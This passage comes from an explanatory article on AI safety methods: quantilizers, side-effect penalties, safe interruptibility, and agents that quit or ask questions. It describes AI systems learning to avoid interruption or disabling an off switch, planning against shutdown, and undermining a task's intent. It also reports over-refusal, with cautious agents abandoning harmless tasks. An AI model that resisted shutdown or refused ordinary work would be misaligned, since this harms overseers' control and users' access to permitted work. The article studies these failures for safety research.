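If q is 0.01 and the source does 0.001 units of harm on average, the quantilizer does at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 units on average. It reaches this bound only if all the source's harm comes from the top-scoring 1% of its actions. The bound holds however badly the designers chose the score.

The bound applies to the average, so a single failure can still be very large. If the source would cause a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer may cause one as often as once in 10,000. The same limit applies to successes, so if the source would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 10,000. Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is that the source has to be safe to sample at random, yet its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

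### Many steps and doubtful sources

The guarantee weakens quickly if the quantilizer makes a new choice at each step. Each choice can make an action 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of n choices can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. Suppose a careful trader places an unusually large sell order on one day in 100, at random, and the market crashes only if this happens three days in a row. The trader causes a crash in one three-day period in a million. If large orders score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 places one every day and causes a crash in every three-day period. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* gives a similar warning about trading day by day.

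If the harm at each step doesn't depend on the other steps, the total harm grows only in proportion to n. Choosing once among complete plans restores the original 1/q, but then the source has to supply complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an efficient way to quantilize over many steps when the unknown harm is a penalty within the reward.

The guarantee is also weaker when the source is less safe. Without any selection, the neural network in the robot study broke a safety rule in 10.3% of runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that used whole runs from this network as its source would have no useful guarantee, because ten times 10.3% is more than 100%.

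For an AI agent, the source would probably be another learned model. Developers already do something similar when they penalize a language model during training for straying too far from an earlier version of itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed in theory that such a penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the model it must stay close to only predicts what a trusted person would do. The paper's experiment with a language model suggested the problem could matter in practice, although the systems of 2024 were too weak to show it exactly.

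People may weaken the limit too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an operator can keep adjusting the risk setting for better results until the system suddenly fails. Also, if a quantilizer builds new agents, it has no special reason to make them quantilizers.

Carey tested the idea in three simulations, each with a flawed score. In one, a hopping figure earned points for leaning forward, and the program that maximised its score fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three simulations, but only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, in the hopping task with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. In the hopping task and the remaining task, an action could have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. A source's average can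 then look harmless because the benefits and harms cancel out, while the quantilizer selects mostly the harmful actions.

Khattar and colleagues tried a related remedy, which picks a candidate at random but makes high-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. With 75 candidates, it raised the share of safe runs by about four percentage points for two kinds of checker error and by about one point for the third. The best degree of randomness depended on the kind of error.

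### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the system maximise its score but lowers that score if the system changes the world more than necessary. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) seeks a general definition of "low impact" that would restrain even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal.

Relative reachability measures an action's impact by which situations it makes harder or impossible to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores a situation γᴺ if the agent can reach it in N steps, where γ is a number just below 1, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. The agent receives a penalty if its action lowers these scores compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase is penalized because the score of every situation with that vase unbroken drops to 0.

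Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead. The designer picks some extra goals that have nothing to do with the task, and the agent pays for changing how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

score = R − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after the action, and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and doing nothing leaves it able to score 10, 10 and 20 on three extra goals. Deleting old files earns 5 but changes those figures to 10, 2 and 12, a penalty of 16/40 = 0.4. Compressing the files earns 3 and changes them to 10, 9 and 19, a penalty of 0.05. With λ = 20, deletion scores −3 and compression 2, so the agent compresses. With λ = 5, deletion wins by 3 to 2.75.

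The formula penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses. It would penalize an agent for picking up a password to a company's whole account, even if the agent never used it, because the password would let the agent achieve far more.

Early tests of both penalties used small grid worlds. In one kind of puzzle, an agent with a suitable penalty took a longer route to its goal instead of pushing a box into a corner where the box would be stuck. Overman and Bayati note that the original method is harder to use on real tasks because it requires working out the best possible result for every extra goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their version uses scores from several overseers and adjusts λ after each action. In tests on coding tasks and games, it kept the rate of violations close to a chosen target. But it learns from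 violations after they happen, which is too late if the first one does serious damage, such as deleting a database.

More fundamentally, a penalty on impact can't easily distinguish intended effects from side effects. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to build someone a house with as little impact as possible. Because living there would change the owner's life, the system might build the house and then keep the owner out. A penalty can also miss harm if it measures only the agent's remaining money, which is the same whether the agent pays $400 to the right account or the wrong one. Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for a system that is already driving a car.

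### Learning from interruptions without learning to avoid them

Even a cautious system may need someone to stop it. If it is still learning, it can learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box down a corridor and 6 for taking a longer route. On half its trips down the corridor, staff stop it halfway and send it back with no points. Using the corridor then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to take the longer route, where nobody stops it.

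In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out when a learner avoids this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives their definition: a learner is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether a learner meets the definition depends on how it values a step. Sarsa, a standard learning method, uses the action that actually came next, so it counts the forced returns, and it values entering the corridor at 5. Q-learning uses the best action that could have come next, which was to keep going, so it values entering at 10. Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it explores enough and the interruptions don't prevent it from learning.

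*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for safe interruptibility by giving an agent access to a button that disables its off switch. A safely interruptible agent has no reason to use the button. Q-learning agents are safely interruptible, while Sarsa and policy-gradient agents aren't, although a simple modification sometimes fixes them. Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, so they can't assume that these agents are safely interruptible.

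The result also covers only what a learner picks up from interruptions. An agent that can plan might work out that it can't finish a task once it is switched off, even if no one has ever stopped it. Rewarding the agent for shutting down can backfire, because it may then behave in ways that make people want to shut it down. Taylor and colleagues wrote that work on this problem, including Orseau and Armstrong's, had "major shortcomings". Safe interruptibility also doesn't help anyone notice that an agent needs to be stopped.

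### Teaching agents to stop or ask

An agent that notices it is out of its depth could stop by itself. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 language models and 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or unlocking a door, with instructions that left out something important. They told each model that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another model graded the results from 0 to 3:

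| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by only 0.17, so they also needed instructions on when to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues think helpfulness barely fell because the models mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4o was an exception and lost about a quarter of its helpfulness.

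The tests were designed to be dangerous, so they provide little evidence of how often a cautious agent would abandon ordinary work. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 tasks are dangerous, and an agent quits 72% of those and 5% of the rest. It would quit about 14 dangerous tasks and 49 harmless ones.

By asking a question, an agent can sometimes finish a task it would otherwise abandon, but it has to know what it lacks. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) separates three cases. The agent should ask the user when the user's wishes are unclear, request what is missing when it needs a tool or permission, and decline when nobody could do the task in the current set-up. The paper also cites an earlier test, QuestBench, in which models that could solve complete logic problems picked the right question about incomplete ones only 40–50% of the time.

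In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers hid part of the task from five models but let them ask for it. In some failures, an agent that had to put an object in the correct box didn't know the sorting rule and chose a box without asking.

Bonagiri and colleagues changed only the instructions, but training may have a more lasting effect. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded models for asking useful questions at the right moment, and the models completed more tasks in shorter conversations. The reward is hard to design because an agent rewarded for every question will ask too many, while one rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn to guess instead of asking.

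### Limits inside and outside the model

Self-limitation can reduce the average loss a great deal without changing the worst case. Take the invoice agent that goes wrong on one night in a hundred and loses $38,400, an average of $384 a night. Suppose training makes it stop after the first wrong payment in nine out of ten of those nights:

0.01 × (0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $38,400) = $42

The average falls by almost 90%, but the agent can still lose $38,400 in a night. A harness that allows only one payment per invoice prevents that loss, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the company's payroll to a supplier. Only the agent's caution can prevent that, unless someone has written a rule about payroll files.

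The two kinds of limit also fail differently. An agent that wrongly believes its payment failed will use the same belief to decide whether to stop, so one mistake both causes the error and keeps the agent from stopping. The harness can take over part of the limiting by drawing several plans from a trusted model and making the quantilizer's random choice itself, or by letting a different model decide when to quit. This protects against a mistake in the agent's reasoning, but not against one that both models share.
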